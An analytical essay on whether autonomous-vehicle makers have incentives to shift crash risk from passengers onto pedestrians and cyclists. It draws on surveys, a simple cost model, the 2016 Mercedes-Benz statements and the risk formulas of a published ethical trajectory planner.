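# Autonomous vehicles that protect passengers at the expense of other road users: incentives, evidence, ethics and regulation

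## What does it mean for a car to shift crash risk onto other people?

In an autonomous vehicle, software does all the driving without human supervision, at least in defined places and conditions. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in simulated traffic, points out that such vehicles already operate in some US cities. The companies behind them sell cars or rides, so their customers are mostly the people inside. Part of the crash risk falls on people outside, such as pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other cars, who pay the company nothing and were never asked for their consent.

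The worry is that a manufacturer might make its vehicles safer, faster or smoother for its customers while leaving more of the danger to everyone else. Whether companies have an incentive to do this, whether engineers could build such a vehicle, and whether any company has done so are separate questions. A vehicle could also shift risk onto others without anyone intending it.

### Passengers, third parties and supervision

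A passenger is anyone riding in the autonomous vehicle in question. Third parties are the pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in other vehicles whom that vehicle may injure. Someone riding in one autonomous car is therefore a passenger of that car and a third party to any other autonomous car that may injure them.

Vulnerable road users are third parties who have no vehicle body around them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets safety requirements for new vehicles, defines them similarly, as non-motorised road users, particularly cyclists and pedestrians, and users of powered two-wheelers. This definition excludes people in other cars, though the behaviour of a much heavier vehicle also affects the safety of someone driving a small car.

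Driver assistance is software that steers and brakes while a human must supervise and remains responsible. Many cars with such software look as if they drive themselves. *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a vehicle is not autonomous if a person inside it, or one monitoring it remotely, can be at fault for a mistake that leads to a crash. Terms vary by jurisdiction. In EU law, an "automated vehicle" may still need its driver to step in, while one that moves without any driver supervision is "fully automated". The distinction also matters for evidence, because the crash record of a driver assistance system reflects both the software and the humans who supervise it.

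### Risk, and whose risk it is

Risk analysts define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, a definition that Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, applies to driving. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which "risk" can mean a bad event, its cause or its probability. By the analysts' definition, a nuclear reactor with a 0.01 percent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries a risk of one death. For a road user, risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do to that person. A design can lower this risk by making the collision less likely or less harmful.

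This multiplication can produce odd-looking equivalences. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about an autonomous vehicle stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. The table lists what might go wrong if the vehicle moved into the left lane for a better view. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the information from a camera in its current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 percent, which also gives 1. Goodall warns that these numbers are only examples. The same table includes both a truck hitting the vehicle, which endangers the people inside, and the vehicle hitting a pedestrian. The total penalty doesn't show how much of the risk falls on each group, so finding out whether a design shifts risk requires a separate sum for each.

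The passengers' gain can also be something other than safety, such as time. Goodall cites two values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. The first is a value of a statistical life, the sum people are willing to pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet drives a little faster past parked cars. Each trip carries one passenger and takes a minute less, and one additional pedestrian dies in every 100 million trips. Over those trips the passengers save about 1.7 million hours, worth some $22 million, which is more than twice the $9.4 million assigned to the death. But the passengers get the whole gain and pedestrians bear the whole loss, so the change shifts risk onto pedestrians even though it makes no passenger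 safer.

### Three designs for one city

The table below gives invented figures for three possible designs of autonomous vehicle in a city with 100 road deaths a year. In this simplified example, every vehicle in the city switches to the same design and people travel as much as before, by the same means, so deaths can be used to measure risk. Everyone in a vehicle counts as a passenger.

| Invented example: road deaths per year | In vehicles | On foot or bicycle | Total |
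|---|---|---|---|
| Today, human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Design A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Design B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Design C | 2 | 44 | 46 |

All three designs reduce total risk by about half. Design A halves the deaths in each group. Design B cuts deaths in vehicles by 83 percent but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by only 12.5 percent. Design C nearly eliminates deaths in vehicles, but four more pedestrians and cyclists die each year than before.

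An absolute risk shift, such as design C, lowers passengers' risk or gives them speed or comfort, but raises third parties' risk above what it was. A relative risk shift, such as design B, lowers everyone's risk, but third parties gain less than they would under an available alternative, in this case design A. If nobody could build A, or if it would be too expensive to get on the road, B would just be a large and uneven improvement. To show an absolute shift, a critic needs a trustworthy figure for third parties' risk before the change. A relative shift is much harder to show from outside the company, because the critic has to establish that the manufacturer could have built something else.

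B and C both result in fewer total deaths than A. A regulator who looked only at the total would choose B. A company that looked only at its passengers would choose C, although C results in one more death than B overall, because eight fewer people die in vehicles but nine more die outside them. Neither would choose A, the design that best protects people on foot and on bicycles.

The figures also don't show a company's motives. A passenger-first design, which gives harm to passengers more weight than equal harm to third parties, might well result in B or C. Software that recognises cars more reliably than it recognises people might also result in either.

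One possible dividing line between B and C is today's level of harm. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, would allow vehicles to give cyclists more space at the expense of less vulnerable road users, provided the total harm to those users does not rise above its current baseline. That condition is meant to protect everyone else when cyclists get extra care. If it is used instead to protect pedestrians and cyclists when passengers get extra care, it rules out C and allows B. B would still fit poorly with the recommendation's aim of narrowing large gaps between groups in harm relative to time spent on the road, because the risk of people on foot or bicycle relative to that of people in vehicles grows more than fivefold under B.

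### From the single dilemma to millions of trips

Much of the debate about the ethics of autonomous vehicles has concerned more dramatic cases. In a typical one, described by Goodall, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, too late for the car to stop. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. Such cases are modelled on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In it, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one.

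Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, explain why engineers cannot dismiss such cases by promising to avoid crashes. They call a car built only to avoid crashes an "implicit ethical agent", a term from the philosopher James Moor. Its actions have ethical consequences, but its makers have given it no explicit way to weigh one kind of harm against another, so it has no basis for choosing when every path is likely to hurt somebody.

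The dilemma also has a statistical version. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, credit the same 2019 paper with the idea of "statistical trolleys". They write that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, some accidents become unavoidable, even when any one occurrence will almost certainly end well.

In an example with invented numbers, a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year on narrow two-way roads. If the vehicles pass close to the cyclist, each pass has a 3 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist and a 1 in 100 million chance of a head-on collision that kills a passenger. If they pass half a metre further out, the chances become 1 and 2 in 100 million. Passing close therefore kills an average of three cyclists and one passenger a year, while passing further out kills one cyclist and two passengers. Whoever sets the distance largely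 determines who dies, even though no vehicle ever faces a choice between two lives. A manufacturer that put its passengers first would keep the vehicles close to the cyclists and accept four deaths a year instead of three. Its customers would never notice, because a single car that overtakes ten cyclists a day would need about 27,000 years to do so 100 million times. Only someone who can pool the whole fleet's records could see the pattern.

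Goodall found a real proposal of this kind in another patent. A vehicle in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves away from the truck and towards the car, presumably because a crash with the car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, Goodall argues, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and none of them would have consented to the transfer of risk. Many human drivers also edge away from trucks, so existing crash rates may already reflect part of this shift. But they do it inconsistently and on instinct, whereas an engineer who writes it into software decides it in advance for every vehicle that runs the code.

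People seem to think differently about cases like these than about the tunnel. Krügel and Uhl showed participants in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let them slide it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Of the 4,104 participants, 1,807 passed both comprehension checks, and they tended to move the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. They did so even when they had to imagine themselves as the passenger and the move raised their own risk. In the 2016 surveys reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, participants instead preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what. Krügel and Uhl's participants risked nothing by sliding a picture of a car, so the experiment doesn't show which cars people would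 buy. It does show that ordinary people can understand the distance between vehicles as a moral choice and have views about it.

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little the car would know and how tyres and brakes behave. If that is right, the car in the tunnel case should brake, and there is a case for dropping such dilemmas altogether. The argument does not settle how much room a car should leave cyclists when overtaking, because braking does not avoid that choice.

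Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how engineers build the software. Autonomous vehicles rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from training examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to devote half the training data to unavoidable crashes. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and might even lead it into unavoidable crashes more often. If the second programmer is right, the design that saves the most lives could be one that hits five people instead of one in some rare emergency. Designers have to decide for the whole range of situations the car will meet, and they cannot simply copy a verdict on one scene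 into the software.

Dilemmas still have a more modest use as tests of a principle. Goodall's example is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Software that always minimised harm would hit the one with the helmet, and most people who see that result will want to change the principle. In their report to the Commission, Bonnefon and colleagues treat dilemmas as a limit case of risk management, partly because it may be hard to say when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma.

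The bull bar in the title of the 2019 paper is a much older way of changing who gets hurt. It is a frame, traditionally steel, mounted on the front of a vehicle to protect it in collisions, for instance with cattle. An ordinary bumper gives way to some extent when it hits a person, but a rigid bar passes the force on to the pedestrian's body. A driver who fits one does not choose a victim and may never hit anybody, but across many vehicles and many years more pedestrians die or suffer serious injuries. The benefit to the driver can be very small, since EU law defines such devices by their purpose of protecting the vehicle's external surface from damage. The European Commission (2003) reported that car makers in Europe had committed to fitting no rigid bull bars to new vehicles from 2002. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 78/2009* (2009) and its successor set technical requirements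 for the bull bars that remain on sale.

Regulators could act on bull bars and on heavy and tall cars because these features are visible and laboratories can test them. If an autonomous car keeps half a metre from a cyclist, that distance comes from a number in its program or from behaviour the program learned from training data, and nobody can see it by looking at the car.

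## Why would a profit-maximising manufacturer put passengers first?

A profit-maximising manufacturer still has reasons to prevent deaths. Customers may pay more for a safer car, and courts or regulators may make the manufacturer pay for deaths its cars cause. But customers mostly pay for their own safety, which is the first reason to expect manufacturers to design cars that put passengers first.

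### What people say they would buy

The best-known evidence comes from six online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran in 2015 and published in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They paid US residents 25 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most questions were about a car that must kill either its passengers or some pedestrians. Scores run up to 100.

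| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76 percent thought it more moral than killing the ten |
| 2 | 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23 percent approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car when a family member rides along | Median likelihood 19 if the car would sacrifice them both, 50 if it would protect them |
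| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten, given a share of 100 points | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | A law that enforces the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such regulation | Median likelihood 21 with it, 59 without |

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reuses the 2016 questions to test language models, and it includes one version of the Study 3 scenario. You and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can stay on course and kill them, or swerve through a barrier into the river and kill you both. Even with a relative in the car, the participants in 2015 rated the sacrifice as somewhat more moral than not, with an average between 54 and 66 (the 95 percent confidence interval),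 but they didn't want to buy a car that would make it. They weren't very keen to buy a car that protects its passengers either, since their median rating was 50, the middle of the scale.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Each person is safest in a car that protects its passengers while all other cars would sacrifice theirs, but that is impossible if everyone buys the protective kind. A manufacturer that offered only cars that would sacrifice their passengers would risk losing customers to a competitor, whether or not it has a moral duty to avoid being the first to sell protective ones. Participants in Study 1 seem to have expected cars to favour passengers more than participants thought they should. On a scale from protecting the passenger at all costs to minimising deaths, the median rating was 85 for how cars should be programmed and 70 for how participants expected them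 to be programmed.

Later US surveys have mostly found the same gap. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,006 US participants to divide 100 points among ten problems that the industry would have to solve before they adopted an autonomous vehicle. The problem of whom to harm when harm is unavoidable received 13.8 points on average, ahead of bad weather with 12.1. The lead was statistically clear but not large, and an even split would have given each problem 10 points.

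Gill then asked participants how to program the car. More of them chose to protect passengers over pedestrians when the car was for their own use, whether bought or rented, than when the question concerned cars in general. The difference remained when he told people that most others had chosen differently, made "no priority" the default, or made each owner's setting visible to the public. The quarter of participants most interested in buying an autonomous vehicle were also the most likely to put passengers first, and they wanted the same rule in other people's cars. If they buy first, early customers will be more likely than the public as a whole to put passengers first.

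People may also be more willing to accept harm to others when they are not driving. In five earlier studies, published in *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020), participants considered harm to a pedestrian more permissible when an autonomous vehicle made the decision than when they imagined making it themselves in an ordinary car. They held the vehicle responsible. The effect was weaker when the potential victims were five pedestrians or a child.

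Results from other countries are less uniform. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Most British respondents wanted to buy a car that would save the most lives or save their family members, while the Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. But Morita and Managi found a gap in Japan between what people considered moral and what they expected to buy, much like the American one. In China, a 2021 survey of 580 people by Liu and Liu, cited by Takaguchi and colleagues, found that respondents would pay more for a car that saved its occupants. But in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) surveyed 460 Chinese participants and found that more than half were reluctant to buy a car with an "egoism"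 algorithm, which puts its owner's safety first. About as many rejected a purely utilitarian car, and a hybrid of the two did best.

Some of this variation probably comes from the questions, because people asked about buying a car imagine themselves as passengers. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, had people judge the same kind of accident as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and their answers depended strongly on the role.

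### What the surveys can't price

None of these people bought a car, and Gill points out that his scenarios had no real consequences. He cites research in which people who say they will adopt a new product get "cold feet" as the time to buy approaches. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that the big difference in Study 6 reflected public feeling when the issue was very new and might not last.

The scenarios also differ from a real purchase, because respondents know exactly who will die on the bridge, whereas a real design changes small probabilities. People may be more willing to accept small risks for others' sake. Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted some extra risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users. Study 6 participants who turned away from the regulated car may also have been objecting to the compulsion as well as the sacrifice. Takaguchi and colleagues found in both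 countries that people were less willing to buy when all cars had to have the same setting than when buyers could choose.

Money is the largest omission. Takaguchi and colleagues did include prices, by having people choose between pairs of cars that cost £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000 and had different crash settings. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much a setting is worth to a buyer in pounds. If someone would pay £1,000 more for a car that always saves its occupants, a manufacturer knows how much to charge for that promise. But it doesn't know how much the buyer would pay for a given reduction in risk, because nobody has told the buyer how often the setting would matter.

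The surveys make it plausible that many customers, at least in North America, would prefer a car that favours them, but they don't show how much a company could earn by building one. Sales figures could show this only if two otherwise similar cars were on the market, one openly passenger-first and the other not, and no manufacturer appears to offer such a pair.

### A small model of the firm's choice

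Suppose a firm can choose among several designs that cost the same to build. It picks the one with the lowest value of

(V + Lp) × passenger deaths + Lt × third-party deaths.

V is what buyers pay per expected passenger death avoided. If 100,000 buyers each pay $130 more for a car that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they pay $13 million to avoid one expected death, so V is $13 million. Lp and Lt are the firm's expected costs, including compensation, for each passenger and each third party who dies. The firm therefore gives a third party's death Lt / (V + Lp) times as much weight as a passenger's. For an impartial firm, this ratio would be 1.

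If V = $13 million, Lp = 0 and Lt = $2 million, the weight is 2/13, or about 0.15. The firm would then accept up to 6.5 third-party deaths to avoid one passenger death.

If this firm made the earlier fleet that overtakes cyclists, it would choose the close pass. That pass kills three cyclists and one passenger a year and costs the firm $19 million, while the wider pass kills one cyclist and two passengers and costs it $28 million. The firm would choose the wider pass only if each cyclist's death cost it more than $6.5 million. This threshold is half of V because the wider pass saves two cyclists for each additional passenger who dies.

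The $13 million figure is close to the value of a statistical life used by the US Department of Transportation. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. With the current value, the firm would accept up to 7.1 third-party deaths instead of 6.5. But officials use this number to decide whether a regulation or an investment is worth its cost, and they apply it to pedestrians as well as passengers. It is a reasonable guess at what well-informed people would pay for their own safety, but it doesn't measure what car buyers actually pay.

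Making the firm pay for its passengers' deaths reduces the weight it gives to people outside the car: if Lp rises from zero to $2 million, the weight on a third party falls from 2/13 to 2/15. Even a firm that had to pay $13 million for every death, inside or outside the car, would give third parties a weight of only one half, because customers also pay it for passenger safety. (The weight would be higher if buyers paid less for safety because they expected their families to receive compensation.) To be impartial, the firm would have to pay as much for a third party's death as it loses in revenue and compensation together when a passenger dies. The amounts courts make companies pay vary a good deal.

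The same incentive applies even when saving a pedestrian would not kill a passenger. If a software improvement costs $5 million and prevents one death, the firm will pay for it to save a passenger but not a pedestrian. If the firm's other improvements still lower everyone's risk over the years, the result is a relative risk shift, without anyone having to program a preference for passengers.

Time works in a similar way. In the earlier example, where a fleet drives a little faster past parked cars, passengers save time worth about $22 million for each additional pedestrian who dies. If the company could charge passengers the full value of that time, it would collect $22 million and pay $2 million for each of those deaths.

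### Firms that minimise liability

Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, gives a purer version of this kind of argument. He argues that a profit-maximising firm will reduce only the harm it has to pay for, so its robots "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability". He starts from the "bad man" described in 1897 by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who has no interest in his neighbours' ethics but strongly wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. Philosophers and engineers, Casey writes, were debating which moral code to put into robots as if companies would then choose the best one.

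In his main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars, too late for an autonomous vehicle to stop. It can hit all five, or swerve so hard that it overturns with its one passenger. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every injury regardless of fault. One payout is cheaper than five, so the firm programs the vehicle to swerve. Under a rule of contributory negligence, the firm owes nothing to victims whose own carelessness helped to cause the accident. It would then have to compensate the passenger but not the teenagers, so it programs the vehicle to stay on course, even though the two cases are morally identical.

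Casey leaves customers out of this calculation, which amounts to setting V at zero. Including them changes one of his answers, because strict liability is no longer enough to make the vehicle swerve. If V is $13 million and the firm pays $2 million for every death, hitting the five teenagers costs it $10 million and swerving costs it $15 million. The payment per death would have to exceed $3.25 million for the vehicle to swerve.

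Casey's real-world example is weaker. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, tied the car's speed closely to the legal limit on some roads. Casey takes this as a case of engineers following the law when every small change in speed alters somebody's risk. But a conscientious engineer might well choose the speed limit too, so the example can't show whether a firm fears liability or wants to behave well.

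The part of Casey's argument that holds up is his focus on the firm's incentives. A company may employ thoughtful people and still find that a design safer for pedestrians loses money. Casey draws a fairly hopeful conclusion from this, since citizens can change the law until the incentives favour good behaviour even from a "bad" robot. In a footnote, he treats consumer psychology, media backlash and uncertain regulation as complications that would make the firm's behaviour more nuanced but no more ethical. They deserve more attention, because some of them are large enough to reverse the result.

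### When the incentive weakens or reverses

Buyers can pay for safety only if they can perceive it. In the overtaking example, the closer pass lowers a passenger's chance of death by about 1 in 27,000 a year. At $13 million per death avoided, a fully informed owner would pay around $475 a year for that reduction, but real owners would never notice it. If buyers paid for only a tenth of the safety they received, V would fall to $1.3 million and the weight on a third party would rise to about 1.5. The firm would then favour the cyclist, but it would have little reason to protect anyone, since no death would cost it more than $2 million.

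Customers notice how a ride feels. Gill describes a test drive in which the car moves far into the oncoming lane to leave a cyclist plenty of room, which frightens the people on board. They would prefer a closer pass, even though they have seen no crash statistics. Manufacturers can respond to such preferences. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), the chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to large carmakers, says the company can calibrate its software for different styles, such as more aggressive driving for a sports car and more emphasis on safety for a minivan. Preferences about how a ride feels seem to me more likely to influence design than buyers' calculations of risk.

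Vivid dangers can also push V too high. Gill cites research in which people facing a dreadful outcome give little thought to its probability. A promise to protect the family no matter what might therefore sell cars even if the situation it covers almost never arises.

Some buyers also care about people outside the car. If customers paid $3 million for each third-party death avoided, the firm's weight on a third party would rise from 2/13 to 5/13, and it would accept at most 2.6 such deaths to save one passenger. The preference of some Japanese respondents for cars that save pedestrians suggests that buyers in at least some places would pay something to avoid these deaths.

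Public reaction could matter much more. In 2018 an Uber test car with a human safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber later gave up its self-driving programme, which Gill links to the death. Suppose each pedestrian death brings a 1 percent chance of closing a business worth $5 billion. This adds $50 million to Lt and raises the weight on a third party to 4, so the firm will try much harder to spare pedestrians. But a passenger's death might cause just as big a scandal. Adding $50 million to both sides makes the weight 52/63, or about 0.83, which is close to impartial.

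That protection may not last. Gill notes that a single death involving an autonomous vehicle gets far more media attention than the many deaths in ordinary traffic. If such deaths become routine, each will probably threaten the manufacturer less, and customers' payments will again be the main factor in its profit calculation.

Putting passengers first is a more direct threat to a robotaxi operator, which sells rides instead of cars, than to a carmaker. The operator needs permission to keep running, and losing it can stop the whole fleet at once. Its customers also walk and cycle in the same city. A carmaker is paid at the sale, when the buyer is comparing models and thinking about who will ride in the car.

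Operators are also tempted to make trips faster, which Berk points out would let a fleet carry more passengers and earn more, but might increase danger. A company with many vehicles could also favour them over a competitor's cars in a conflict. The transport analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Berk that companies could decide to do this, and Berk found no regulation on the matter in 2024. Mobileye's technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argued that cars should treat one another equally, whoever owns them.

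### The Mercedes-Benz episode

At the Paris motor show in October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who was in charge of driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to describe the policy that the economic argument predicts. Taylor (2016) interviewed him for *Save the driver, says Benz* and wrote that the company would program its future Level 4 cars, which drive themselves under defined conditions, to save the people they carry. Von Hugo's quoted advice was to "save the one in the car" if all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death.

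Von Hugo's stated reason for putting passengers first was uncertainty, not sales. A car could sacrifice its occupants, he said, but in a complex accident nobody knows what happens next to the people it has just spared. This reasoning does not require a car to favour its passengers. Suppose that swerving will certainly kill the passenger and leave the pedestrian with a 30 percent chance of dying, while braking in a straight line will leave the passenger unhurt and the pedestrian with an 80 percent chance of dying. Swerving means 1.3 expected deaths and braking 0.8, so a car that counted both people equally would brake. Von Hugo also said that 99 percent of the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

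*Car and Driver* carried the interview on 7 October, and the headlines grew harsher. *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) observed that the policy would seemingly make the cars more attractive to buyers. On 18 October Daimler, the parent company, published a correction. In the text carried by Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Daimler denied ever deciding in favour of occupants. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. The company said that the press had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words.

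The correction did not supply the missing words. *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had yet notified it of an error. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* contained nearly identical quotations, so a reporter is less likely to have invented them, although all the articles may go back to the same conversation. The quoted remarks are also more conditional than Taylor's own sentence about programming. At most, then, a senior manager thought that future cars should save their occupants in some emergencies. No such car was on sale for anyone to check, and the company disowned the policy within two weeks.

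Daimler's statement also promised to implement the legal framework and whatever society finds acceptable. Casey would have predicted the promise to follow the law, and the reaction to the interview may help to explain why the company also mentioned social acceptance.

*All things equal*, a 2025 study of autonomous-vehicle experts, still cites the withdrawn policy as an announcement by Mercedes-Benz and presumes a commercial motive. Only a few of the experts in that study favoured self-preservation. Von Hugo was still working on driver assistance at Mercedes in 2026. *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system* (Baldwin, 2026) describes a drive with him through San Francisco, during which the car moved over slightly to leave more room for a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the street.

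No manufacturer appears to have announced a passenger-first rule since 2016. The companies in Berk's article talked about preventing crashes, driving calmly and keeping to speed limits. Jalopnik had explained why they might prefer these subjects to saying whom their cars would save. A carmaker that promises to save its occupants sounds monstrous to everyone else, and one that promises to save pedestrians is telling its customers that their own car might kill them. Carmakers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid making either promise.

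## How does a planner divide risk, and what changes if it counts only its passengers?

A manufacturer could favour its passengers most directly in the planner, the part of the driving software that compares possible paths and picks one. Many planners score each path with a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted risk, delay and discomfort, and whoever writes the formula decides whose risk it includes.

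Companies seldom publish these formulas, but university researchers do. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that counts the risk to everyone it detects. The researchers released its code, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the paper. Geisslinger tested the planner further in his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

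### From many paths to one

The planner first generates possible paths for the next two seconds by combining several sideways positions with several speeds. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 28 metres in that time.

A neural network then predicts where the other road users will go. It uses their recent movements and a map of the lanes to predict each one's most likely position at every tenth of a second, with a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. For each path, the planner calculates how much of that spread the car's body would cover. This gives the probability of a collision at that moment, which the planner multiplies by the estimated harm to each person. A person's risk on a path is the highest value of this product over the two seconds.

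Next, the planner sorts the paths into four groups: those the car cannot physically drive, those that run into something, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It scores only the paths in the best group available. The score includes risk, delay and discomfort if there are valid paths, and only risk otherwise. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and the planner begins again a tenth of a second later.

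### Mass and harm

The harm estimate depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For two parties A and B, the formula is

change in A's speed = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × closing speed.

The closing speed is √(vA² + vB² − 2·vA·vB·cos α), where vA and vB are the two speeds and α is the angle between the directions of travel. In a head-on crash, it is the sum of the two speeds.

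When a 2,300 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian takes 2,300/2,380, or about 97 percent, of the change in speed. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 48 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. If the same car hits a 1,200 kg car, the lighter car takes 66 percent of the change, so the formula also puts people in small cars at a disadvantage.

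A second formula turns the change in speed, Δv, into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1·Δv − c_area)).

This S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near 1. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them, and deliberately left out age and gender.

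H is the probability of a serious or fatal injury, so a death counts the same as a serious injury that the victim survives. The researchers did not want to rank the two. But if serious injuries are more often fatal for pedestrians than for people in cars, the scale understates the harm pedestrians face.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose an autonomous car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road. If it passes wide, it has a 0.001 chance of touching an oncoming car, which would cause a harm of 0.05 to the one person in each car. If it passes close, it has a 0.0008 chance of hitting the cyclist, which would cause a harm of 0.6 to the cyclist and almost none to the passenger. These numbers are invented, and the probabilities are far higher than in real traffic. The following totals are probability times harm, multiplied by a million.

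| Invented example: expected harm per million passes | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0 | 50 |
| Cyclist | 480 | 0 |
| Driver of the oncoming car | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 480 | 100 |

A planner that counts only its passenger passes close, while one that counts everybody equally passes wide and causes about a fifth as much harm. A planner designed to minimise collisions would also pass close, because passing close causes 800 collisions per million passes and passing wide causes 1,000. Engineers could therefore produce the same behaviour as a passenger-only planner just by leaving harm out of the formula.

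A milder preference for passengers may not change the planner's choice here. If the planner gives third parties a weight of w, relative to 1 for passengers, passing close scores 480w and passing wide scores 50 + 50w, so it will pass close only if w is below about 0.12. It would still pass wide with the weight of 2/13 that the firm in the earlier model gave a third party's death. That same weight would lead to the close pass in the earlier overtaking example, as would any weight below a half, because the danger to the passenger there was a fatal head-on collision.

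The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which we assume would delay the passenger but add almost no risk. The passenger-only planner would never wait, because passing close neither delays its passenger nor makes them less safe. An impartial planner would wait if the delay added less to the score than the 100 units of harm from passing wide.

A maximum acceptable risk can override these scores. If no path may expose anyone to more than 100 units per million passes, no planner can choose the close pass, not even the passenger-only one. The wide pass is still allowed because it exposes two people to 50 units each. A limit of 10 units rules out both passes, so the car has to wait. But the limit must cover people outside the car. If it applied only to the passenger, a limit of 10 would forbid the wide pass and allow the close one.

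Geisslinger simulated a similar case, in which the car followed a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming truck traffic. Without a limit on risk, the car overtook because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighed the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind, although nobody had programmed a rule about scooters or safe distances. This result depended on planning two seconds ahead. With only one second, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking and might have started the manoeuvre.

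### Four ways to count several people's risk

Adding everyone's risk together is only one way to treat people equally. The Munich planner combines four terms, where R is a person's risk, H the harm to that person, and n the number of people counted:

- **Total risk:** (R1 + … + Rn) / n, the average risk.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk, |Ri − Rj|, over all pairs of people.
- **Worst-off:** (the largest H)^γ. This ignores how likely the harm is. The exponent γ shrinks the result so that it doesn't swamp the other terms.
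- **Responsibility:** r1·R1 + … + rn·Rn, where r measures how far each person is responsible for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

In the dissertation, the full risk score is

wB × total risk + wE × equality + wM × worst-off − (wB / n) × responsibility,

where wB, wE and wM are weights that somebody has to choose. In the cyclist example, the first three terms all favour the wide pass.

Combined with the total-risk term, the responsibility term multiplies each person's risk by 1 − r, so the risk to a pedestrian with r = 0.5 counts half as much in that combined term as the same risk to one with r = 0. People get a higher r if they break traffic rules or have more room to avoid the collision, like a driver following another car. Every motor vehicle also gets a small r because of the danger its mass creates. The researchers keep r below 1 so that the planner never ignores anyone's risk, but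 they leave the values open. A company could therefore give a high r to all pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing, which would shift risk from its customers to these pedestrians, and present this as fair.

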